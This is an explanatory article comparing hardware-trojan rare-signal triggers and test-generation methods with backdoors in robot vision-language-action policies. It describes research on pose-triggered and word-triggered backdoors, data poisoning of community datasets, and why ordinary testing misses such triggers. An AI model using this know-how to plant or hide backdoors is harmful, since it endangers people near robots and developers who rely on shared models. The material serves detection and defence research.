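# Rare-signal triggers in hardware trojans and the search for state-triggered backdoors in robot policies

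## Hidden triggers in chips and in robot policies

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit that stays dormant until certain signals inside the circuit take unusual values. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022), a paper on finding these trojans, gives a simple example. A circuit has 150 internal signals that rarely take one of their two possible values, and an attacker adds gates connected to four of them. When all four signals take their rare values at once, the added gates flip one of the circuit's outputs. Otherwise, the chip works normally. A tester who knows that the attacker used four signals, but not which four, has about 20 million combinations to consider (150 × 149 × 148 × 147 ÷ 24).

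Robot policies can also have hidden triggers. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to control a small arm with six joints. The arm did its tasks from ordinary starting positions but failed when it began from one chosen pose. The pose alone triggered the failure, without any unusual object in front of the camera or unusual word in the instruction.

Chip engineers have long built tests around rare conditions. Whether this approach would also uncover a robot pose that triggers a backdoor depends on how much robot policies have in common with chips, starting with how people build them and who has access during that process.

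### Circuits, triggers and payloads

A digital circuit consists of gates joined by wires. A gate takes one or more values, each 0 or 1, and produces a new value by a fixed rule. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and an inverter outputs the opposite of its input. Engineers call each wire a net and the list of all gates and nets the netlist. To test a chip, they apply a set of input values, called a test vector, and compare the outputs with those expected from the design. Manufacturers do this to catch ordinary defects, such as a wire stuck at 0.

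A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harmful effect that follows. *MERO*, an early paper on testing for trojans by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, gives a small example in which the trigger is three nets carrying 0, 1 and 1, and the payload is a wrong value on a fourth net. The other seven combinations have no effect. A second example uses a counter that advances each time a condition occurs and causes the malfunction only at a particular count, so a test that produces the condition once may miss the trojan.

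There are too many possible trojans to check each one. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that a benchmark circuit of only 451 gates could have around 100 billion distinct trojans, with each limited to at most four trigger nets and one payload net. Industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025).

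Attackers have an opportunity to tamper with chips because most companies that design chips do not make them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that modern factories are so expensive that design houses prepare a digital layout and send it to a separate manufacturer, called a foundry. Someone who intercepts the file could alter it, and so could a single employee at the foundry. No software update can remove the change after the chip is made. Outsiders can also affect the design stage, because designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry and rely on other companies' software.

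The US National Institute of Standards and Technology white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates a malicious designer as a greater danger than a malicious manufacturer. The designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger, while the manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, where inspectors can find it more easily. But a manufacturer's changes may be harder to find than this suggests. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of standard cells, the stock building blocks of a layout, that perform opposite logical functions but look nearly or entirely alike in electron microscope images. Swapping one for the other adds no hardware.

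It is unclear how often any of this happens. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) notes a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" and attributes it partly to the difficulty of detecting a well-made backdoor. That may be right, but confirmed cases would also be scarce if almost nobody attempted these attacks.

### How a robot policy works and learns

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA policy, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write such a policy as a probability distribution, which without its time indices is

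π(A | I, ℓ, q).

Here I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction and q for the proprioceptive state, the robot's readings of its own joint positions. A is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the network receives new images and readings, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

The most important input for a pose trigger is q. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all recent VLA policies include q and that most use only the current reading. When a task begins, that reading is the initial state, which for a six-jointed arm is six angles. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, their policy succeeded 54.6% of the time without the readings and 57.7% with them in the best of five arrangements, so the average benefit was small. The readings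 can affect behaviour more than this small benefit suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which a policy came to rely more on the readings than on the cameras, and made the movements for finishing a task that had visibly failed.

These policies learn mostly by imitation. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which presents Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, describes the usual arrangement. A person steers the robot through a task, often by moving a second "leader" arm that the robot copies, while a computer records the images, joint readings and movements. Each recorded attempt is called an episode. Behavioural cloning then trains the network to give a high probability to whatever the person did, by minimising the average of −log π(a | I, ℓ, q) over the recorded moments, where a is the person's action.

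This objective measures only agreement with the recordings. If a few recordings pair an unusual condition with a useless movement, the network lowers its training error by learning to make that movement under that condition. It can do so without getting worse under other conditions.

Most developers don't train a policy from scratch. They start from a model that already handles images and text, often one that somebody else has also trained on robot data, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot. Kadam and Parsa call this approach the default. It leaves developers dependent on other people's models and, often, on other people's recordings.

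### Backdoors and poisoned demonstrations

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a road-sign classifier. The backdoor made the classifier read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it only on ordinary images would have accepted it. The backdoor also survived further training. After the researchers retrained a backdoored US classifier on Swedish signs, it did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

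In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, applied the outsourced-training attack to VLA policies. Their attack success rate, the share of triggered episodes that end as the attacker wants, was close to 100%, and fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Some early work on neural-network backdoors came from hardware security researchers. Siddharth Garg, who co-wrote *BadNets*, had helped devise a defence against hardware trojans the year before, and his group describes that defence on NYU's *Hardware Security* page.

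An attacker who takes no part in training can still poison the data by slipping altered examples into a collection that somebody else will train on. Guo and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. The assumption is plausible in robotics. According to Cadene and colleagues, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format by September 2025, and a robot arm good enough for recording data costs about 225 euros.

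Some of that material already goes into widely available models. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained a small VLA policy on 481 such community datasets, totaling about 22,900 episodes. They selected the datasets by robot type, number of episodes, general quality and frame coverage, and had another model rewrite vague or missing task descriptions. These steps were meant to correct sloppy data, not to detect sabotage. Rewriting might delete a stray word from an instruction by chance, but it doesn't change the recorded joint positions.

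In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (July 2026), Bühler and Schutera tested how little poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a robot policy. They fine-tuned three versions of SmolVLA to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square, using 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. The trigger was a single word in the instruction. Each version then made 120 attempts on a real arm, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end.

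| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word sent the arm to one fixed position, where it stayed, and anyone watching would have noticed. The version with one poisoned episode is in some ways more troubling. Its predicted movements on recorded test episodes stayed about as close to the human demonstrations as before, but on the real arm the brick hardly ever reached the square, a failure that looks like clumsiness.

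The top row of the table shows that even the clean policy did much worse when a strange word appeared in its instruction, so the fair measure of one poisoned episode's effect is the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, not the fall from 50%. The claim that poisoning left normal performance intact rests on 30 attempts per version, which is enough to rule out a collapse but too few to reliably detect a decline of ten points.

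Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one robot and one trigger word, and they poisoned a small fine-tuning set. An attacker would need roughly 230 episodes to poison the same proportion, about 1%, of the community data used to train SmolVLA itself, and Bühler and Schutera leave open whether that would work. The number could be lower if the count of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as some results on language models suggest. The extrapolation hardly matters for a hobbyist or small laboratory that downloads a few hundred episodes and fine-tunes a robot arm's policy on them, because that is already close to the conditions of the experiment.

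### What a test has to do

A test for a hidden trigger in a chip or robot policy has to activate the trigger, make its effect visible, and flag that effect as abnormal.

To reach the trigger, a tester must produce the condition the attacker chose. For the circuit of Gohil and colleagues, this takes a test vector that drives all four nets to their rare values at once. For the arm, it takes an episode that starts at the trigger pose or near enough to it. Routine testing is poorly suited to this. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) points out that users test a network on the kind of data they expect it to receive, so an attacker will choose a trigger outside that data. A high score on ordinary data is therefore no evidence that the network is free of backdoors.

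An active trojan can still go undetected, because its effect has to travel from the payload to a measurable output. If the payload flips a net that feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate still outputs 0 and the error disappears. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore computed two scores on a random sample of possible trojans. Trigger coverage is the share whose trigger a test set activates, and trojan coverage is the share whose effect also shows at an output. On one benchmark circuit, a conventional set of test vectors activated 94% of the sampled trojans with two trigger nets but exposed only 58%.

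Whether a backdoor's effect on a robot is visible depends on what the tester records. Guo and colleagues, like Bühler and Schutera, aimed to make the robot fail its task, which any success count will register. A test that records only whether the brick reached the square would miss an arm that delivers the brick but swings too close to somebody's face on the way.

The two fields differ most in how easily a tester can recognise the effect as abnormal. A chip tester normally has a golden netlist, a trusted copy of the design that contains no trojan. The tester simulates the same test vector on it, and a single mismatched output bit proves that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues observe that the buyer of a neural network has no golden version to compare with, and that people expect networks to make occasional mistakes. Bühler and Schutera's clean policy failed about half of its ordinary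 attempts, and a policy with that failure rate will fail three times in a row about one time in eight, even without a backdoor.

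## What makes a circuit signal rare, and why trojan triggers use such signals

Many nets take one of their two values far less often than the other, and a trigger built on such values is hard to activate by chance. A net's signal probability is how often it carries a given value under an assumed distribution of inputs. Jayasena and Mishra (2023), in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, define the rareness of a signal S as the smaller of its two probabilities:

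rareness(S) = min(P(S = 0), P(S = 1)).

A net that carries 0 during 10% of a simulation and 1 during the other 90% has a rare value of 0 and a rareness of 0.1. A lower rareness means a rarer signal.

Ordinary gates routinely make one output value rare. If the four inputs of an AND gate are independent and each is 1 half the time, the gate outputs 1 only when all four are 1, which happens once in 16 input vectors on average. For a four-input OR gate, 0 is the rare value, with the same probability. Sending two independent AND outputs into another AND gate lowers the probability of a 1 to 1 in 256. But sending one of them into an OR gate with an independent input that is 1 half the time gives a signal that is 1 about 53% of the time, so the number of gates a signal has passed through is a poor guide to how rare it is.

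Two circuits that compute the same function can also have different rare nets. In an example from Jayasena and Mishra, a circuit with three inputs has one gate that outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and another that outputs 1 only when the first is 1 and the others are 0. Each does so one time in eight. A simpler circuit with identical outputs has no net rarer than one in four. Shrinking five real designs of 10,000 to 300,000 gates by 5% to 12% reduced the number of nets with a rareness below 0.1 by 3% to 12%, so most of the rare nets remained.

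Researchers usually set a rareness threshold and call every net below it rare. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many nets qualify. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated circuits with 100,000 random vectors and used a threshold of 0.2, which made 297 of the 1,010 nets in a benchmark circuit called c2670 rare. Gohil and colleagues used 0.1 and counted 43 in their version of the same circuit. If a net never takes one of its values in a simulation of 100,000 random vectors, that value's true probability could still be about 3 in 100,000, or the circuit's logic could make it impossible.

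### Combining rare nets

A trigger that requires several rare values at once is much rarer than any one of them. If four independent nets each take their rare value with probability 0.1, all four do so together with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 vectors. The chance that n random vectors all miss an event of probability p is

(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

A test with 10,000 random vectors misses this trigger 37% of the time, and one with 30,000 misses it about 5% of the time. Gohil and colleagues point out that with twelve such nets, the probability that a random vector activates the trigger falls to one in a trillion. A tester applying a million random vectors per second would then wait more than eleven days on average for the trigger to activate.

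The same arithmetic shows why rare nets suit a trojan designer. A trigger could use fair nets instead, but it would need 14 of them to bring its probability of firing below one in 10,000. A trigger with more inputs needs more gates and wiring, which take up space and draw power that somebody might measure. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection*, limited the trojans they modelled to four trigger nets for this kind of reason.

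A trigger can be rare without using any rare net, however. *TroPUF* (2026) studies trojans in circuits that identify a chip by its response to a given input. One of its triggers combines parts of the input by XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and compares the result with a hidden constant. Each bit of the result could be 1 half the time, even if the whole result almost never matched the constant. Lists of rare nets are useful because many triggers are likely to use those nets, but they do not cover every trigger.

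### When rare values clash or coincide

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the nets are independent, and nets in the same circuit often share inputs. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, give a small circuit with five inputs and four nets of interest, A to D. If the inputs are fair, each of the four nets takes its rare value one time in four. The combinations behave very differently from one another:

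| Nets at their rare values together | Frequency if independent | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |
| A and C | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
| C and D | 1 in 16 | never |
| A, B and C | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 |
| A, B and D | 1 in 64 | never |

C takes its rare value only when the third and fourth inputs are both 0, and D only when those two inputs differ, so C and D can never take their rare values together. In the last row, any two of A, B and D can take their rare values together, but all three cannot, because A requires the fourth input to be 0, B requires the third to be 0, and D requires the two to differ.

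At the other extreme, one rare value can guarantee another. *Trojan Playground* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2023) describes chains of nets in which activating the rarest one activates all the rest. For example, suppose a circuit has four independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and three AND gates in a row. The first gate outputs 1 when the first two inputs are 1, the second when the first three are, and the third when all four are. The Product of the three gates' probabilities is 1 in 512, but all three output 1 whenever the last one does, which is once in 16 vectors on average. A trigger that uses all three outputs is therefore no better hidden than one that uses only the last.

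Multiplying signal probabilities can give the wrong rareness when the signals share inputs. Jayasena and Mishra list a rareness of 0.18 for a small circuit that includes the expression "B and C and (B or C)", a figure that comes from multiplying ½, ½ and ¾. The true probability is ¼, because "B or C" is always 1 when B and C are both 1. Their results for the five real designs come from simulation, which accounts for shared inputs.

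Gohil and colleagues call a set of rare nets compatible if a single test vector can put all of them at their rare values. Researchers check this with a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds inputs meeting a list of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Saha and colleagues found that many combinations of rare nets are incompatible, which means a trigger that needs one of them can never activate. Sarihi and colleagues cite a review of 83 public trojan benchmarks in which only three met all five of the reviewer's criteria, and impossible triggers were among the faults. A trojan with an impossible trigger is harmless, so a test should not be penalized for failing to activate it.

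### How many triggers there are

There are about 1.7 billion ways to choose four nets from the 451-gate benchmark circuit c880, which is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' estimate of roughly a billion triggers. Lyu and Mishra give 100 billion triggers for the same circuit. That looks too high for triggers alone, and it matches the earlier figure for complete trojans, which include a payload.

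Considering only rare nets makes the search smaller. In an example from Gohil and colleagues, 150 rare nets give about 20 million sets of four. But the number of sets grows quickly as the rareness threshold rises, because doubling the number of rare nets gives about 16 times as many sets. One of their larger benchmarks has 1,151 rare nets, which form about 73 billion sets of four.

These totals overstate the number of tests a tester needs. Saha and colleagues point out that a vector that puts many nets at their rare values also activates every trigger made from a subset of those nets. One vector that does this for 50 nets covers all 230,300 sets of four. Compatibility therefore matters to the tester too, because the larger the sets of rare values that can occur together, the fewer vectors it takes to cover them all.

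### Triggers that need a sequence of events

The triggers above depend only on the values that nets carry at one moment. A sequential trigger has a small memory and responds to what has happened over time. *TroPUF* includes two. An ordered-sequence trigger activates after three particular inputs arrive in the right order, and any wrong input resets it. The other is a counter like the one Chakraborty and colleagues describe, but it advances with every start pulse, so no single event has to be unusual, and the trojan stays dormant until the chip has been used many times.

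Random testing can take far longer to activate a trigger that needs a sequence of events than one that counts occurrences of a single event. If an event occurs in 1% of vectors, a counter that needs eight occurrences reaches its total after 800 vectors on average. A trigger that needs three different events, each equally rare, in a fixed order on consecutive vectors takes a million vectors on average.

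Chakraborty and colleagues tested trojans with a counter that advances only when two rare nets take their rare values at the same time. They applied 100,000 random vectors to three benchmark circuits. In one, trigger coverage fell from 94% for trojans without a counter to 49% for trojans with a 32-state counter. In another, it stayed at 100% throughout. This is roughly as expected, since a counter multiplies the wait only by the number of occurrences it requires, so it evades a long test only if the underlying condition is already rare. Chakraborty and colleagues expected similar results for other sequential triggers with equally rare conditions, provided that the trigger never returns to an earlier state. The ordered-sequence trigger in *TroPUF* does return to an earlier state whenever a wrong input arrives, so the high coverage for counters does not carry over to it.

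### Estimating rarity without simulation

Engineers can also estimate rarity from the netlist alone. Popryho and colleagues use SCOAP, a method from 1980 that gives each net three whole-number scores. Two controllability scores measure the effort of setting the net to 0 and to 1, and an observability score measures the effort of carrying the net's value to an output where a tester can see it. Higher scores mean more effort.

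The calculation starts at the circuit's inputs, which score 1 for either value. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so its score for 1 is the sum of its inputs' scores for 1, plus 1. It outputs 0 when any input is 0, so its score for 0 is the lowest of its inputs' scores for 0, plus 1. A four-input AND gate fed directly by circuit inputs therefore scores 5 for a 1 and 2 for a 0. If its output is also an output of the circuit, each of its inputs has an observability score of 4, because the tester must hold the other three at 1 to see that input's value.

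Sarihi and colleagues measure how lopsided a net is by dividing the difference between its two controllability scores by the larger one. The AND gate's output gets (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. A result near 1 suggests that the net almost always carries the same value.

SCOAP scores are quick to compute but only loosely related to probability. Going from 4 to 16 inputs raises an AND gate's score for a 1 from 5 to 17, while the probability of a 1 falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 65,536. Building the four-input gate from a chain of three two-input gates raises the score from 5 to 7 without changing the probability. SCOAP also does not account for shared inputs. The AND of a signal and its inverse can never be 1, yet its score for a 1 is only 4, which makes it look easier to set to 1 than the output of the four-input gate.

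Popryho and colleagues used these scores to look for rare nets in designs with 30,000 to about 1.8 million nodes. They ranked nets by the larger controllability score plus a multiple of the observability score. In the Ibex processor core, deeper nets usually ranked as rarer, but some nets at modest depth were among the highest-ranked because they were very hard to control. Part of the trend with depth comes from the ranking formula, which counts a net as rarer if its value is hard to observe. Sarihi and colleagues, who excluded nets that were too hard to observe, found that most rare nets in two much smaller circuits were at the lower logic levels, near the inputs. Neither result identifies a particular depth for testers to focus on.

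SCOAP treats each clock cycle separately, so it also doesn't measure how unlikely a sequence of events is. Popryho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

### Rare under which inputs?

How rarely a net takes a given value depends on the circuit's inputs as well as its structure. The four-input AND gate outputs 1 once in 16 vectors if each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each input is 1 with probability 0.9, the same gate outputs 1 for 66% of vectors, and 0 becomes the less common value. If each input is 1 with probability 0.1, it outputs 1 only once in 10,000 vectors.

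The order of the inputs can matter too. Islam, Sah and Katkoori (2020), in *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs*, studied how often nets switch between 0 and 1 in circuits that do arithmetic. Consider the bit that records whether a number is negative. For bell-shaped data centred on zero, the bit is 1 half the time, so by signal probability it is as far from rare as a net can be. How often it changes depends on the correlation ρ between one number and the next:

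probability of a change = arccos(ρ) ÷ π.

When successive numbers are unrelated, the bit changes at half of all steps. At a correlation of 0.9 it changes at 14% of steps, and at 0.99 at fewer than 5%. A slowly drifting temperature reading could leave such a bit unchanged for long periods, while random test vectors would flip it often. Some researchers define rare nets by how often they switch and others by signal probability, so they can classify different nets as rare.

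Because a processor's natural inputs are programs, *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) measured rarity while a simulated processor ran standard benchmark programs chosen to resemble real applications. It traced rare signals back to events with a recognisable meaning, such as a user program asking for an instruction from a page missing from memory while the processor is still updating its table of addresses. How rare this event is depends on the benchmarks, and it could be common in a set with more programs that run short of memory.

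### Hidden in testing, reachable in use

Researchers test detection methods on hypothetical trojans, so they must make assumptions about how an attacker would choose a trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues drew trigger nets at random from the list of rare nets and discarded impossible combinations. Saha and colleagues argued that an attacker would care about the probability of the whole trigger rather than the rarity of each net. In most of their benchmark circuits, about 30% of sampled trojans had triggers with a probability below one in a million, and they evaluated their tests on trojans from this group. A run of 100,000 random vectors would miss a one-in-a-million trigger about 90% of the time.

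They also gave a reason why an attacker might avoid the very rarest triggers. Few triggers had probabilities below about one in 10 million to one in 100 million, so a tester could keep track of them. Slightly less rare triggers would be more numerous and therefore harder to track. The argument is sensible, but there are too few confirmed trojans to check whether real attackers choose triggers this way.

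Adding rare nets to a trigger does not always make a trojan harder to detect. In three circuits, Sarihi and colleagues detected every trojan in some groups whose triggers each used five rare nets, but missed some trojans with fewer. Each group had at most 32 trojans, so the result shows only that the number of rare nets is an unreliable measure of how well a trigger is hidden.

A trigger that never occurs is useless to the attacker. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the attacker wants a condition that is unlikely to arise in testing but can arise over many hours of use. For example, a trigger with a probability of one in a trillion has about one chance in 10 million of appearing in 100,000 random test vectors. A chip that processes a billion new random inputs per second would encounter it after about 17 minutes on average. Real inputs are seldom random, so the trigger could appear much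 sooner or not at all.

An attacker who can choose the chip's inputs does not have to wait for a rare event to happen by chance. Hasan and colleagues analysed one processor to find rare events, had a language model write programs intended to produce them, and ran those programs on two other processors. The programs produced more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. An event that almost never occurs in ordinary programs can therefore still be easy to cause for someone who knows which event to target.

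## Circuit tests that exploit rarity, and what they miss

A tester who doesn't know which nets the attacker chose can still work out which nets rarely take one of their values, then pick test vectors that put those nets at their rare values often and in many combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009 with MERO ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), which is the baseline for most later methods.

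MERO adapts N-detect testing, a method from manufacturing tests. Engineers had found that a test set that detects each possible stuck wire in at least N different ways also catches more defects of other kinds. Chakraborty and colleagues applied this idea to rare nets. If every rare net takes its rare value N times under varied inputs, several of them are more likely to do so at the same time.

### How MERO builds a test set

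MERO starts with a trusted netlist, a list of its rare nets, a large pool of random vectors and a target number N of times each rare net should take its rare value. It simulates each vector, counts how many rare nets take their rare values, and ranks the vectors by that count from highest to lowest. It then works down the ranking, flipping each vector's bits one at a time and keeping a flip only if the count rises. The improved vector joins the test set if it brings at least one rare net closer to N. Nets that have already reached N no longer count. The search stops when every rare net has reached N or the pool runs out.

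In the five-input circuit described earlier, with rare nets A to D, the vector 00000 puts A and C at their rare values. Flipping the first bit loses A, so MERO undoes it. Flipping the second bit adds B, so MERO keeps the change, giving 01000. No other flip helps, because changing the third or fourth bit gains D but loses two of the others. MERO therefore favours vectors like 01000 until A, B and C have each taken their rare values N times. After that only D counts, and flipping the third bit of 00000 becomes an improvement.

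Chakraborty and colleagues justified the repetition with a short calculation. Suppose the tester applies T random vectors, and one trigger net takes its rare value with probability p₁. It does so T·p₁ times on average, so reaching N takes about N/p₁ vectors or more. Let T = c·N/p₁, where c is at least 1. If the whole trigger has probability p, the expected number of activations S is

S = T·p = c·N·p/p₁.

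For q independent trigger nets, p is the product of their probabilities, and p₁ cancels:

S = c·N·p₂·p₃·…·p_q.

Doubling N doubles S, the expected number of trigger activations, but each extra trigger net multiplies S by another small fraction. If N is 1,000, c is 1 and each net has a probability of 0.1, S is 100 for two nets, 1 for four and 0.0001 for eight.

The calculation assumes random vectors, but MERO selects vectors that make rare values occur more often. For the benchmark circuit c2670, it produced 8,254 vectors with N set to 1,000, so any net that reached the target took its rare value in at least 12% of them, however seldom it does so under random inputs. The probabilities for independent nets still multiply, though. If four independent nets each took their rare values in 12% of those vectors, all four would do so together in about two vectors on average. Eight such nets would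 almost certainly never all do so in the same vector.

### What MERO achieved

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on eight benchmark circuits with a rareness threshold of 0.2 and N = 1,000. In the two circuits where they varied N, coverage stopped improving at about 200. They scored each test set on up to 100,000 randomly chosen trojans per circuit. The averages were:

| Test set | Two-net triggers activated | Two-net trojans exposed | Four-net triggers activated | Four-net trojans exposed |
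|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional manufacturing vectors | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random vectors | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Conventional vectors did badly because they only have to reveal each stuck wire, which seldom requires several rare values at once. Such test sets are also short. In a later comparison by Gohil and colleagues, a commercial tool produced an average of 89 vectors per circuit, which activated about 10% of four-net triggers.

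MERO's main advantage over random vectors was its smaller test sets. They averaged 14,534 vectors, about 85% fewer than the random sets, and activated slightly more triggers. In two of the eight circuits, they activated fewer four-net triggers than the random sets did. MERO helped most in a circuit called s15850, where it raised coverage of four-net triggers from 48% to 80%.

A threshold of 0.2 also allows triggers that are fairly easy to activate. Four independent nets that each take their rare value with probability 0.2 will all do so once in 625 random vectors on average. Saha and colleagues reran MERO with a threshold of 0.1 and tested it on triggers with an activation probability below one in a million. It activated between 21% and 76% of them, depending on the circuit.

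### Searching for combinations directly

Saha and colleagues replaced bit-flipping with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good vectors and changes them at random. They scored a vector higher for each rare net it activated and added a bonus if it activated a sampled trigger that few earlier vectors had reached. They then ran a satisfiability solver on the triggers the genetic algorithm had missed, typically 5% to 10% of the sample, and for each one the solver either found a vector or reported none. With about as many vectors as MERO, this method activated 57% to 96% of the triggers.

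MERO also often fails to activate the rare signals it targets. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra examined 1,000 rare signals in part of a cryptographic circuit, with N set to 100. MERO never activated about 340 of them. It flips one bit at a time from a random starting point, so it may never reach a signal value that requires many input bits to be set in a particular way.

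Jayasena and Mishra use automatic test pattern generation (ATPG), software that finds test vectors for stuck wires. To check whether a net is stuck at its common value, a vector must drive the net to its rare value. They use the ATPG tool to generate a vector that detects this fault, add a constraint that rules out that vector, for example by fixing one input bit to its opposite value, and repeat until they have N different vectors. About 780 of the 1,000 signals reached the full 100 activations. On seven benchmark circuits, the method detected 94% of sampled trojans on average, compared with 30% for MERO.

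Even when MERO reaches its target for every rare net, it can miss many triggers. Lyu and Mishra found that in the circuit c5315, MERO put every rare net at its rare value at least 1,000 times but activated only 50.6% of their sampled triggers. They concluded that a test generator should look for combinations of nets, and built one that does, called TARMAC.

TARMAC represents the rare nets as points in a graph and joins two points if some vector can put both nets at their rare values. A set of points that are all joined to one another is called a clique. Every trigger that can activate forms a clique, because a vector that activates it puts all its nets at their rare values. But in some cliques, such as A, B and D in the five-input circuit, the nets can't all take their rare values at once, so TARMAC also uses a solver to check whole sets.

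Lyu and Mishra proved that the shortest test set that activates every possible trigger built from the listed nets has one vector for each maximal compatible set. A set of compatible rare nets is maximal if no other rare net can be added to it. The five-input circuit needs three vectors: one for A, B and C, one for A and D, and one for B and D.

Larger circuits can have far too many maximal sets to list, so TARMAC samples them. It picks a rare net at random, goes through the others in random order, and keeps each one that the solver finds compatible with those already chosen. Sampling loses the guarantee but works well when the sets are much larger than the triggers, because an eight-net trigger probably lies inside many different sets of 200 nets but few sets of 20. In c2670, TARMAC activated all the sampled triggers with fewer than 100 vectors, even when each trigger used 16 nets. MERO activated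 less than 5% of the 16-net triggers.

The solver becomes a bottleneck in large designs. In Jayasena and Mishra's tests, TARMAC could not process a complete encryption core of about 91,000 signals. They built a version that uses the ATPG tool to find compatible sets. For 130 rare nets, building the graph takes 130 queries instead of 8,385, one for each pair. Their version detected every sampled trojan in the seven benchmark circuits and 91% of those in the encryption core.

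On two complete processor cores, it detected only 59% and 55% of triggers made from the 130 rarest signals, after more than five days of computation for each core. At a rarity threshold of 0.01, the cores had 9,887 and 19,481 rare signals, even after Jayasena and Mishra removed thousands that looked rare only because they never change. High scores on small benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of performance on complete processors.

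### Learning which nets go together

Gohil and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves its choices by trial and error, to search for compatible sets. Their system, DETERRENT, starts each round with one random rare net and adds others. The reward at each step is the square of the number of compatible nets collected so far. A precomputed table of compatible pairs stops the agent from choosing nets that clash with any in the current set. After training, a solver produces one vector for each of the largest distinct sets.

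For c2670, the agent kept returning to similar sets and missed other combinations. Gohil and colleagues changed the training objective to penalise predictable choices, which made the agent explore more.

The evaluation of DETERRENT used 100 sampled trojans per circuit, each with a four-net trigger and a rareness threshold of 0.1. Across four circuits, DETERRENT activated 95.75% of triggers on average, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC and 86.5% for TGRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that learns which input bits to flip. On a small processor with 1,005 rare nets, DETERRENT activated 97% with 1,304 vectors.

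Gohil and colleagues also reported that DETERRENT needed on average 169 times fewer vectors than TARMAC and TGRL. Two circuits account for nearly all of that average: c2670, with 8 vectors against 5,306, and s35932, with 6 against 3,083. In the other five circuits, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to a factor of five. The figures also overstate how many vectors TARMAC needs, because Gohil and colleagues gave it as many as TGRL used. Lyu and Mishra had already reported full coverage of c2670 with fewer than 100 vectors.

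These methods rank differently from paper to paper. The table below shows scores for TARMAC and TGRL on four circuits. The columns marked "four nets" come from Gohil and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.1 and counted activated triggers. Those marked "one to six nets" come from Jayasena and Mishra, who used a threshold of 0.2 and compared outputs.

| Circuit | TARMAC, four nets | TGRL, four nets | TARMAC, one to six nets | TGRL, one to six nets |
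|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 100% | 96% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| c5315 | 61% | 94% | 80.1% | 95.2% |
| c6288 | 100% | 85% | 76.7% | 100% |
| c7552 | 73% | 71% | 47.1% | 99.1% |

On c6288 the order reverses, and on c7552 a near tie becomes a 52-point gap. MERO's scores vary even more. With the same threshold and N, Chakraborty and colleagues exposed 90% of four-net trojans in c2670, while Jayasena and Mishra's run of MERO detected 28% of theirs. The choice of trojans may explain part of this difference, since Jayasena and Mishra used an insertion tool that lets users specify how rarely a trigger should activate. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the trojans.

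Hasan and colleagues (2026) choose events that software can cause instead of arbitrary nets. They measure rarity by signal probability for a single wire, and by how often the number changes for a group of wires that carries a number. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) notes that clique-based, ATPG-based and reinforcement-learning methods all require substantial resources on large designs, and proposes looking for suspicious structure without activating anything.

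### Checking the design without activating the trigger

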